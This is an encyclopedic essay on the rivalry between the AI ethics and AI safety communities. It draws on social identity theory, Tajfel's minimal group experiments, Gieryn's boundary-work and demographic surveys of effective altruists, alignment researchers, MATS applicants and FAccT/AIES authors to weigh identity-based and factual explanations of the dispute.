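# Social identity, demographics and status competition between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

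## The two communities and the theory of group conflict

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community works mainly on systems already in use, and worries about bias, surveillance, labour and the concentration of power. The AI safety community works mainly on the risk that AI will become capable enough to escape human control. Both claim to stand for responsible AI, a broad term for work on making AI beneficial and accountable, but since about 2020 prominent members of each have publicly attacked the other's motives.

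Psychologists and sociologists have studied quarrels between neighbouring groups for decades, and their theories provide one possible explanation for the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. A simpler explanation is that the two communities disagree about what AI will do and which harms matter most.

### Where each community came from

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. The field's main venues are two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025. Recognised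 figures in the field include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist; Emily Bender, a linguist; and Meredith Whittaker, who has dismissed the idea of extinction by AI as a "ghost story".

AI safety has roots in control problems that mathematicians and engineers described in the middle of the twentieth century, but most people who now work on it joined because they want to prevent a catastrophe. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the field's modern classic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early pioneer, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are equally well known. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore collected their 1,780 safety papers partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual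 researchers. Anyone who measures the AI safety community must first decide who belongs to it, whereas the AI ethics community can be identified from a conference programme, although that may draw its boundary too neatly.

Much of the safety community's money and many of its people come from effective altruism, a movement and strand of moral philosophy that seeks to do the most good with the resources available. One large funder from the movement is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose spending on AI policy Politico investigated in October 2023. AI ethics researchers complain that they have struggled to attract funding, but some in the safety community dispute that there is an imbalance.

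Longtermism is an offshoot of effective altruism. Bristow and colleagues define it loosely as the view that a person in the far future deserves the same moral weight as a person alive today. This view alone requires little of anyone. Longtermists prioritize the far future because, as Häggström explains, the number of future people could be vast, so the most important thing about an action today may be its effect on them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For longtermists, few things could be worse than such a catastrophe, because it would prevent all those future lives. Some people in AI ethics, however, use "existential" for threats to the survival of particular people or communities. People can also fear AI without being longtermists. Häggström accepts the longtermist argument but finds it roundabout, since the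 disaster he has in mind would kill people alive now.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The FAccT and AIES conferences began in 2018, and by 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh were calling for bridges between the two sets of concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two much-publicised open letters on the dangers of AI followed in the spring of 2023. In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres published their paper on TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.

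### Why people dispute the labels

Bristow and colleagues disagree with the common shorthand that AI ethics deals with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and a system that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade. The term "near-term" also hints that a researcher is short-sighted, while "long-term" is flattering to the person who claims it. Häggström, whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, wants to drop the terms because forecasts have changed. As late as 2021, forecasts tended to put the decisive breakthrough in AI decades away. By 2024 many put it less than ten years away, and it is odd to call something "long-term" if leading experts expect it this decade.

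The other names have problems too. The word "ethics" cannot distinguish the two communities, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics. Neither can "safety", because a person singled out by biased police software has a safety problem in any ordinary sense of the word. "Alignment", the safety community's term for making AI do what people want, leaves open which people, and it sounds like a euphemism when applied to somebody's credit score or criminal record.

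Bristow and colleagues describe the popular stereotypes of the two communities in order to reject them. The stereotypical ethicist cares only about social harms, attributes them to unjust institutions, thinks recent AI is mostly hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher is a technician who cares only about extinction, believes the hype, and thinks geopolitics and market competition leave developers little choice.

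The perceived division between the two communities has some basis. They assign very different probabilities to AI becoming uncontrollable, and their values differ. The safety agenda is mainly utilitarian and includes future generations among those it seeks to protect, while the ethics agenda gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But neither community trusts technology companies to act responsibly, and they support many of the same policies. Members of each community also disagree among themselves, for instance about open-source models. Many people fit neither group, including accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and security professionals. Bristow and colleagues withheld several of their references and the names of everyone who commented on their drafts because they judged the topic too sensitive. As a result, readers cannot check every attitude the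 paper attributes to either side.

Open hostility is rare in the research literature itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 32 as "radical confrontation", meaning an effort to discredit the other side. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, whatever its author's reasons. The 95.4% is therefore mostly a count of papers that don't discuss the other field, which is normal because most researchers don't write about most topics.

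### The minimal group experiments

According to realistic conflict theory, an older theory of group hostility, groups fight because they want the same scarce things. Muzafer Sherif tested it on boys at holiday camps, where he set up contests that only one group could win and watched earlier friendships dissolve. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether people discriminate even without a contest.

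In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) removed everything that might give people a reason to favour their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they saw on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each boy to a group at random and told him privately which one, saying it was based on his answers. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, identified only by code number and group, and never awarded any to himself.

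The experimenters designed the payment options so that different motives led to different choices. Suppose one option gives 19 points to a member of the boy's own group and 25 to a member of the other group, while another gives 7 and 1. A boy who wants the most points for his group chooses the first option, while one who wants his group to come out ahead chooses the second, even though his group gets 12 fewer points. Fairness influenced the boys' choices, but they consistently favoured their own group and cared more about coming out ahead than about the size of the gain. Billig and Tajfel later found the same pattern when they told participants openly that the groups had been assigned by chance, so a shared taste in painters cannot be the explanation.

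Early critics objected that participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel answered that if a mere hint about groups makes people compete, when they could as easily have split the money fairly or joined forces to get the most out of the experimenter, we still need to explain why it takes so little. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the same thing happens outside a laboratory. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic studies, questions whether it does, because participants had no information about merit, need or past favours, and people in real life usually do. AI researchers, for example, can read each other's papers.

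The basic effect has held up well. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in every country they studied, although its strength varied a good deal. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were about four and a half times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. Participants with a generous disposition discriminated more than selfish ones, which suggests that good intentions would not make the two communities immune. In a meta-analysis, Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues found that bias grows when group identity is prominent or when people come to see the other group as immoral, and shrinks when researchers stress egalitarian values.

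### Social identity and threatened standing

Tajfel and Turner (1979) built a theory on these results in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They meant it to supplement realistic conflict theory. The theory has three parts. People sort the social world into categories (categorisation). They include some of those categories in their self-image (identification), and this part of the self-image is their social identity. They also judge their own group, the in-group, by comparing it with another group, the out-group (comparison). Because people want to think well of themselves, they want the comparison to favour their group.

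People compete for status with an out-group only if they care about belonging to their own group, the situation allows a comparison on something both groups value, and the out-group seems a relevant rival. Groups that are similar and close are more likely to seem relevant rivals, and the two AI communities fit this description very well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had believed only months earlier that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

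Experimental support for the similarity claim is mixed. Turner had 144 male students discuss an issue in groups of three and then rate their own group's work against another group's. Groups showed more bias against similar rivals than against dissimilar ones when the experimenters had told them that arts students were definitely better than science students at this sort of task. Without a fixed ranking, as is the case between AI ethics and AI safety, similar groups showed no more bias than dissimilar ones, and sometimes less.

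Members of a group whose standing is low or under threat can respond in three ways. Some leave for a better-regarded group, which Tajfel and Turner call individual mobility. Others turn to social creativity and change the terms of the comparison by finding a new measure, treating a despised trait as a virtue, or choosing a weaker group to compare themselves with. In one study, children given poor materials for building a hut drew attention to what they had made around it. Others engage in social competition and try to reverse the ranking directly, which produces the most hostility when money or power is at stake. People reject a low position fastest when they think the ranking is both unfair and open to change. A dominant group that believes it has earned its place may fight back just as hard.

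It isn't obvious which community is dominant. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers have hijacked the debate and get a better hearing from governments, while safety researchers complain that ethicists dismiss a mortal danger as science fiction and punish people socially for raising it. Each group can sincerely see itself as the one under threat, so the theory predicts defensive behaviour from both.

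### Boundary-work

Researchers also compete over who counts as an expert. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science to the public and found that their description changes depending on who their rival is. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy, and as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. Gieryn used the term boundary-work for the way scientists select certain features of their work to draw a social line between it and something less legitimate. They do this to expand into territory held by another profession, to monopolise authority by casting rivals as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

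His example of monopoly is the fight over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The city's anatomists said that the phrenologists' theories were too vague to test, that they put a quasi-religious mission ahead of knowledge, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The anatomists won. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas but still excluded the phrenologists.

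Gieryn did not think the people in his examples were acting in bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. He also expected specialties within science to argue in the same way, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this in the AI dispute, in arguments over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. But showing that someone is doing boundary-work does not show that the boundary is in the wrong place. The anatomists, for example, were right about skulls even though they were also defending their field.

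### Identity or honest disagreement

The theory predicts that members of the AI ethics and AI safety communities will treat the other community as more uniform than it is, will argue about the other's right to speak as well as its claims, and will care about their relative standing even when this somewhat hinders their own goals.

The rival explanation starts from a disagreement about facts. Häggström's core question is whether existential risk from AI is real. If it isn't, safety research draws attention and money away from people who are suffering now, but if it is, calls to stop talking about it are dangerous. Bristow and colleagues likewise treat the gap in risk estimates as one root of the dispute, and they list good faith among the things it puts in doubt. Someone who is sure that a danger is imaginary will naturally wonder why intelligent people profess to believe in it, and money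 or ideology will come to mind. Attacks on motives can therefore grow out of a factual disagreement even if group identity plays no part.

Häggström's essay shows how hard these are to separate. He argues that ethicists rarely offer good arguments against existential risk, so he looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss it, such as a habit of mocking science fiction or a political view of every harm as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He calls these explanations speculative, and they may be correct. But a social identity theorist would also expect a partisan to explain their own side's beliefs by the evidence and the other side's by psychology.

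Tajfel and Turner admitted that outside the laboratory it is nearly impossible to tell a conflict of interests from a struggle for standing. A group that defends its higher pay usually wants both to keep the money and to stay ahead of the other group. The best evidence of a struggle for standing is people giving up something they value to deny the other group a gain, as the schoolboys did with their points. One example would be an ethics researcher who wants a law on AI audits but opposes it because safety researchers drafted it. If the quarrel is about facts, such cases should be rare, and people who agree about the risks should get along whichever community they come from.

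## Who belongs to each community

The AI safety community is commonly pictured as young white men from elite universities who worry about superintelligence, and the AI ethics community as women and people of colour who worry about discrimination. This picture is partly accurate, but parts of it come from looking at a few famous people or from treating the whole effective altruism movement as the AI safety community. If it were fully accurate, the boundary between the communities would follow existing divisions of gender and race, which would give members of each a second reason to see the other as an out-group.

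The evidence is uneven because effective altruists and safety organisations survey their own members on age, politics and much else, while most of the numbers on ethics researchers come from the names and affiliations on conference papers.

### Effective altruists

The biggest survey on the safety side covers effective altruists, only some of whom work on AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs it every year or two, and 2,078 people took part in 2024. Of those who gave a gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three quarters of respondents were white and about a tenth were Asian, and the median age was 31.

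The movement used to fit the stereotype better. In 2014, 75.9% of respondents were men and the median age was 25. In 2018, 83.4% were white. The male share stopped falling around 2018 and has since stayed between 66% and 71%. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of early joiners, which could mean that the movement now recruits more women or that women leave it sooner.

The survey supports the claim about elite universities. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's 25 highest-ranked, and almost 80% one of the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common. These figures partly reflect effective altruists' heavy recruiting at elite universities.

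In the survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7.3% called themselves libertarian, a smaller share than in the survey's early years. Between 2022 and 2024, the share choosing "left" fell and the share choosing "centre left" rose. Because the number of respondents also fell by about 40%, one reader suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. Rethink Priorities checked this by tracking respondents from one survey to the next, and the shift seems to have come more from leftists moving towards the centre than from leftists leaving. Of the 228 tracked respondents who chose "left" in 2022, 61 chose "centre left" in 2024, and people on the left had dropped out of the survey only slightly more often than people in the centre.

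Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement, because there is no membership list. Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed people are less likely to answer. That matters for AI in particular, because Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that commitment to the movement predicted people's priorities far better than demographics did. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher, and less engaged ones cared more about climate change and global poverty. Many respondents are donors with ordinary jobs, so the survey describes a pool from which AI safety recruits and is not a census of its researchers.

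### Technical safety researchers

The usual source on the researchers themselves is a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company interested in alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* explains that the company surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where much of the safety community gathers, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

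About 125 alignment researchers responded to a survey. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Among the roughly 250 effective altruists surveyed, who did not work on technical alignment, men outnumbered women about two to one, most respondents were over 30, and about 80% were progressive.

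The nine-to-one ratio of men to women that AE Studio found among alignment researchers is extreme even for computing. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) reports that women hold about 22% of jobs in AI and machine learning, which is about twice their share among the alignment researchers.

The survey drew objections as soon as it appeared. One reader, who had started the form and given up, doubted that busy senior researchers would answer a questionnaire from a company few of them knew. The reader expected the respondents to be junior people on the fringe of the field, often without a full-time job in it. AE Studio replied with a list of respondents' employers that included OpenAI and Anthropic. It said that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also said that $40 for fifteen minutes is a decent rate, even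 when the money goes to charity.

The list of employers is weak evidence, since a single respondent was enough to put an organisation on it. The sample was also fairly inexperienced, with only about 40% having been in the field for two years or more, although the field itself was young and growing fast. For a field this small, 125 people is a reasonable sample. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical safety researchers a year later. Chance alone could shift the male share by about five percentage points either way, but even the lower figure would be far above the male share in AI as a whole.

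If senior people did not take the survey, the field is older than it looks in the results. Their absence is less likely to have inflated the share of men, because AE Studio found no major difference in the gender ratio between newer and more experienced respondents, and the senior researchers in the best-documented training programme are more heavily male than its students.

A second dispute concerned AE Studio's report that the effective altruists it surveyed were lukewarm about longtermist causes. The EA Survey team replied that highly engaged effective altruists do favour those causes. AE Studio said that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged. The EA Survey team answered that its own sample held more such people, including over 500 who worked for effective altruist organisations, and that they favoured longtermist causes. This disagreement is a reason for caution about AE Studio's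 figures on effective altruists. The same caution applies to its figures on alignment researchers, whom it also recruited through forum posts, and especially to the more detailed ones on politics.

Both surveys also miss people who never visit the forums. By one count, only 150 of 954 AI safety papers in 2026 involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the field's growth now comes from researchers elsewhere, whose demographics may be closer to those of computer science in general.

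### People entering AI safety

MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has better records than any survey. Its fellows are a reasonable guide to who is entering AI safety, since it has trained 446 of them in four years and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. There were four men for every woman among the scholars and twelve for every woman among the mentors, although with so few mentors their ratio depends on one or two people. Among applicants the ratio was 4.6 to one, and it fell to 2.6 to one for the following summer.

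The newest figures come from MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers four cohorts up to the summer of 2026. Men made up 73% of applicants in the first of these cohorts and 67% in the last. The share of women rose with every cohort, from 24% to 31%, and is now higher than in the EA Survey. These shares leave out many applicants, because MATS has a gender on record for only 1,373 of the 2,210 people who completed an application in 2026.

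Most MATS fellows are men mainly because more men apply, and selection adds little to the imbalance. Across the four cohorts, mentors judged 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants good enough for a place. In 2026, when MATS moved to a centralised and partly blinded review, the rates were 8.3% and 7.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

But the fellowship also has tracks for policy and governance. When MATS compared the interests of 719 earlier applicants, the field that most disproportionately attracted women was governance, and the one that most disproportionately attracted men was mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network). MATS pointed out that men also predominate in software engineering, physics and mathematics, where many applicants interested in interpretability train. A rise in women applicants may therefore change the policy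 side of AI safety sooner than the technical side.

The records on race are much poorer. Most racial groups in a cohort are small, and many applicants in the third of the four cohorts have no recorded race, so MATS draws no firm conclusion. This is a large gap, because "white" is half of the stereotype and the only solid figure supporting it describes effective altruists.

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% three cohorts later, and stayed there. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%, then dropped to 8% in 2026. That drop is probably an artefact, since a quarter of that year's applicants aren't listed under any level of education. The summary beside the table describes applicants as less and less credentialed, but in the years with complete data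 they became more credentialed.

### Authors at the ethics conferences

The main study of the AI ethics community is now old. *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 papers from ten leading computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. It examined whether a field that studies harm to under-represented groups had more members from those groups.

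Men made up a smaller share of the ethics authors (67.6%) than of the computer science authors (78.8%). Over the three years, the male share fell by 12 percentage points at the ethics conferences and 9 at the computer science conferences. The difference between these declines is too small to show that the trends differ.

The results on race surprised the researchers. They classed 52% of the ethics authors as white, compared with 37.2% at the computer science conferences, and the white share in ethics rose over the period. The share of Black authors was about the same in both fields, at 3.4% in ethics and 2.7% in computer science.

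Geography explains much of the gap in white authorship. Researchers based in the United States held 74% of authorships on ethics papers and 42% on computer science papers. Researchers based in China held 19% of computer science authorships but only eight authorships in ethics over three years. A quarter of computer science authorships were based in China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Japan. If almost none of those authors were white, the white share of the remaining authorships was about 50%. This rough calculation suggests that ethics conferences had a larger share of white authors mainly because few researchers from East Asia took part, and much less because they attracted a different mix of people within Western countries.

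Authorships in ethics were also concentrated at prominent institutions. Google was the most common affiliation, with 5% of authorships. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were in the top five, and Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley were in the top ten. The ten most common institutions had a larger share of authorships in ethics than in computer science. These figures cover where people worked, while the EA Survey's university rankings cover where they studied, so the two are not directly comparable. But institutions alone give little reason to consider a safety researcher from Oxford more privileged than an ethics researcher from Stanford, or the reverse.

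### Reading gender and race from a name

Acuna and Liang built a program on BERT, a language model from Google, to predict each author's gender and race from their name. They did not ask authors to report either. Names carry some information about both, and in a large group, wrong guesses in opposite directions can cancel out, so the estimated share of each gender or race may be roughly right. If the errors lean one way, the estimate will be skewed.

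Inferring gender from names is less reliable for some regions than for others. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) compares a full set of authors with those whose gender its researchers could reliably infer from a name. China's share was much lower in the second set, and the shares of Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were also lower, because many names there don't reveal gender. A study must either drop such authors or guess their gender. In Acuna and Liang's data, this is a bigger problem for the computer science conferences, which had many Chinese authors, than for the ethics conferences. The 67.6% figure is therefore somewhat more reliable than the 11-point gap.

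Race is harder to infer from names. Many Black and white Americans share both first names and surnames, so a program will tend to classify a Black author with a common English name as white, the larger group. Errors especially distort small percentages. If the program mistook one white ethics author in fifty for a Black author, it would add a percentage point to a figure of 3.4%. Acuna and Liang's margins of error cover chance variation, and a systematic mistake by the program could shift the results well beyond them.

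The method also assigns identities to people, although people decide for themselves how they identify. AI ethics researchers have often criticised software that does the same by assigning a race or gender to strangers.

### More recent evidence from the ethics side

Acuna and Liang's estimates of gender and race cover 381 papers, only about the first fifth of those that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted at FAccT and AIES up to July 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the estimates for later years.

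The closest thing to an update is a study of researchers in a neighbouring field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) searched the field's main archive of papers for fifteen topics and took the top 50 authors for each. This gave him 150 authors who work on fairness, bias or ethics and 600 who work on other subjects, such as machine translation. He inferred gender from the pronouns in biographies, news articles and professional profiles rather than guessing from names.

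Women made up 34% of the fairness group and 18% of the others. The 34% is close to what Acuna and Liang's 67.6% implies for FAccT and AIES, even though Tint used a better method on different people several years later. The geographical pattern also looks similar to earlier findings. North American institutions employed 48% of the fairness researchers and 40% of the others, while Asian institutions employed 10% and 27%. But the fairness group included one of the two researchers in Africa and everyone in Oceania.

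Tint took the 50 names for each topic from a search engine that favoured active and prolific authors. Students and occasional contributors would rarely make the list, so his figures describe the more visible researchers in the field.

Tint also asks why women cluster in fairness research. Some presumably choose it because bias affects them. Others may find it more welcoming, and once a few women hold senior positions, students see people like themselves there and follow. He regards the clustering as partly a success and partly a failure, since it may also mean that the rest of NLP pushes women out. If so, the larger share of women in AI ethics reflects conditions in the fields they left or avoided as much as it reflects ethics itself.

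In an online poll about FAccT in the summer of 2025, voters broadly recognised that the conference leans towards the United States and the West, and they wanted that to change. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) ran the poll for *Taking Stock at FAccT*, and 128 people voted on statements about the conference, most of which other participants had written. When someone proposed local meetings for people who can't get a visa, 71% agreed and nobody disagreed. Participants were anonymous, which let them speak freely, but Dudy and colleagues therefore can't tell who they were. The 128 also don't necessarily represent the community, whose main online channel has nearly 2,000 members.

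### Attendees of colour

In 2022, Data & Society, a research institute in New York, used funding from FAccT to study how people of colour experience AI conferences. *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The lead researcher attended FAccT, AIES and NeurIPS, a much larger machine learning conference, and interviewed 16 attendees and organisers. Another 102 people answered a survey, although only 53 finished it. The study was designed to record these experiences, so it cannot show how common they are at the conferences or how white attendees would have answered the same questions.

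Many respondents enjoyed parts of the conferences. Several felt more welcome at AIES because two Black computer scientists, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rediet Abebe, gave keynote talks. At NeurIPS, people found friends and mentors through Black in AI, a group that Abebe founded with Timnit Gebru.

Respondents repeatedly complained of tokenism, saying that organisers invited a few people of colour and treated them as spokespeople for everyone else. They also complained that colleagues mistook identity for expertise. In one panel, the moderator put questions about race only to the panellists of colour, regardless of what they had studied. A respondent who had followed AIES for years found its leadership "too white". People who had served as organisers pointed out that the few prominent scholars of colour already receive more invitations than they can accept.

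One interviewee had encountered more racism at FAccT than at any other conference. This person said they minded it more there because the people responsible build careers on fairness, whereas nobody at NeurIPS claims to be an expert on it. When Tafesse returned to FAccT in 2023, she found more community groups and advocates on the programme, but attendees of colour still told her about being excluded.

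These accounts count against the idea that AI ethics is a community *of* the people it is concerned about. We can't conclude from them that it treats people of colour worse than AI safety does, because nobody has done a comparable study of safety workshops. It would be unfair to judge the ethics community more harshly because it was willing to examine itself.

### Which comparisons are fair

The figures below come from people who counted different things in different ways, and the column on method matters as much as the percentages.

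| Group | Sample and method | Men | White | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists (EA Survey) | 2,078 volunteers in 2024, own answers | 68.8% | 75% | Median age 31; 70% left-leaning |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | About 125 volunteers in 2024, own answers | Almost 90% | No figure | Most under 30; about 55% progressive |
| Applicants to MATS | 1,373 who gave a gender in 2026 | 67% | No usable figure | Includes policy and governance |
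| Applicants whom mentors at MATS judged good enough | 107 in 2026 | 71% | No usable figure | Includes policy and governance |
| FAccT and AIES authors (Acuna and Liang) | 381 papers, 2018–2020, guessed from names | 67.6% | 52% | 74% based in the US |
| Computer science authors (Acuna and Liang) | 14,179 papers, 2018–2020, guessed from names | 78.8% | 37.2% | 42% based in the US |
| NLP fairness authors (Tint) | 150 prominent authors, published 2026, from profiles | About 66% | No figure | 48% based in North America |
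| Other NLP authors (Tint) | 600 prominent authors, published 2026, from profiles | About 82% | No figure | 40% based in North America |

The safest comparisons are within a single study. Acuna and Liang applied one method to both kinds of conference, and Tint applied one method to both groups of NLP authors. Both studies found that women make up a larger share of researchers in ethics and fairness than in the surrounding computing fields, though about two thirds of ethics and fairness researchers are still men.

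Comparing effective altruists with ethics authors is riskier. The shares of men are almost identical, 68.8% and 67.6%, but the first comes from self-reports in 2024 and the second from names on papers up to 2020. The male share at the ethics conferences was falling quickly, so it may well be lower today. Even so, describing effective altruism as male and AI ethics as female exaggerates a difference that was close to zero when researchers last measured it.

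Technical alignment researchers are roughly 90% men, compared with roughly 67% in AI ethics, and differences in method can't explain a gap that large. Part of it reflects discipline, since FAccT and AIES also publish lawyers and social scientists, but Tint's fairness researchers work in a technical field and a third of them are women. This part of the stereotype is correct for established technical safety researchers, but less true of the people now applying to join them.

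Effective altruists are probably whiter than ethics authors. The size of the difference is unknown because of how Acuna and Liang arrived at their 52% figure for ethics authors, and it would be wrong to apply the 75% figure for effective altruists to safety researchers without surveying them. The ethics community is not mostly people of colour, and by the best available estimate its share of Black authors is barely higher than in the rest of computer science. Both fields draw on the same small pool of Black graduates. Tafesse and colleagues note that Black students received only 2.4% of new AI doctorates from American universities in 2021.

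Both surveys contradict the stereotype of safety researchers as right-wing libertarians, although the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample were less often progressive than the effective altruists. No equivalent surveys cover ethics researchers' politics or age. People in both communities tend to assume that ethicists are further to the left, and they may be right, but they are relying on what a few ethicists publish and post.

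The picture of AI ethics as a field of women of colour fits its most influential members much better than its average author. Latanya Sweeney's work on discrimination in online advertising helped start the field. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face analysis made more errors on some races and genders than others, and Abeba Birhane and Raji did much to shape later research on datasets and audits. Tafesse and colleagues complain that scholars of colour set much of the agenda but find few people like themselves at the conferences. The best-known figures in AI safety resemble its other members more closely. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell are all men, and so are nearly all the technical researchers whom AE Studio surveyed.

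## How each community trains and rewards its members

Both communities recruit from computer science departments at well-known universities, so a student who worries about AI could end up in either. In AI safety, people gain status by impressing existing members, often online and with little regard for degrees. In AI ethics, people gain status mainly through academic publication, but also by working with those harmed by AI systems and keeping their distance from the companies that build them.

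### An ethnography of AI safety

The main study of AI safety as a community is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what it knows. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of attracting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examined four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

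Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant programme of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Researchers who start from one fund's grantees will tend to find people who know each other. Most recent safety papers come from outside the dedicated safety organisations, so the ethnography probably describes the core of the field better than its edges. Ahmed also criticises the community and considers its fears speculative, although she found most of her interviewees "very earnest".

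### Career advice and web forums

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, puts AI careers at the top of its list of recommended paths. It ranks problems by how important they are, how much extra work would help, and how few people are working on them. The last criterion makes small fields more attractive, and a twenty-year-old can believe that joining AI safety will matter more than becoming another software engineer. Ahmed thinks this argument no longer holds because so much money is now going into the field.

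Recruitment can start before university. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, describes the Atlas Fellowship, which chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants in 2022. It offered scholarships of up to $50,000 and housed the students in Berkeley, where alignment researchers visited to discuss their work. One fellow left convinced and now does research on AI security. Another had also attended a similar programme, Non-Trivial, and said its worksheets seem to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He returned as a facilitator, tried to win over the next intake, and now does alignment research and lives in a house for AI safety people.

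Recruiting others also earns credit, because a student who persuades five classmates to enter the field has in theory done more good than one career could. When the president of Pennsylvania's effective altruism club asked for help on the EA Forum, a reply praised such clubs as a "force multiplier" for producing "value-aligned, high-agency kids". But a former co-president of the University of Toronto's club resigned and said, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt." *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA*, a post on the EA Forum, also objects that career advisers "shuttle" newcomers into a fixed set of causes, including AI safety.

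LessWrong and the EA Forum also rank people by karma, a public score based on readers' votes on their posts. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is more selective. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a job in alignment is not enough to become a member. Applicants must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. This system can look open to a clever teenager because it doesn't require a degree, but a professor with twenty years of publications may see it as a club that wants them to start again at the bottom.

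### Forecasting

Well before ChatGPT, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described forecasting future AI capabilities as a common feature of safety research. Forecasting gives people status because it leaves a record. They assign probabilities to future events, and once the outcomes are known, anyone can rank them by accuracy without knowing where they studied.

The blog Astral Codex Ten and the forecasting site Metaculus run a yearly contest that recently drew 2,975 participants. *Open Thread 419*, which announced the results, called the winner, Peter Wildeford, a "forecasting celebrity" and suggested that readers rely on his geopolitical opinions. Wildeford is also a leader at Rethink Priorities and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so winning a general contest adds to the authority of someone whose views on AI already get attention. The contest can score only near-term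 predictions, but doing well in it also makes people listen to a forecaster's views on the distant future.

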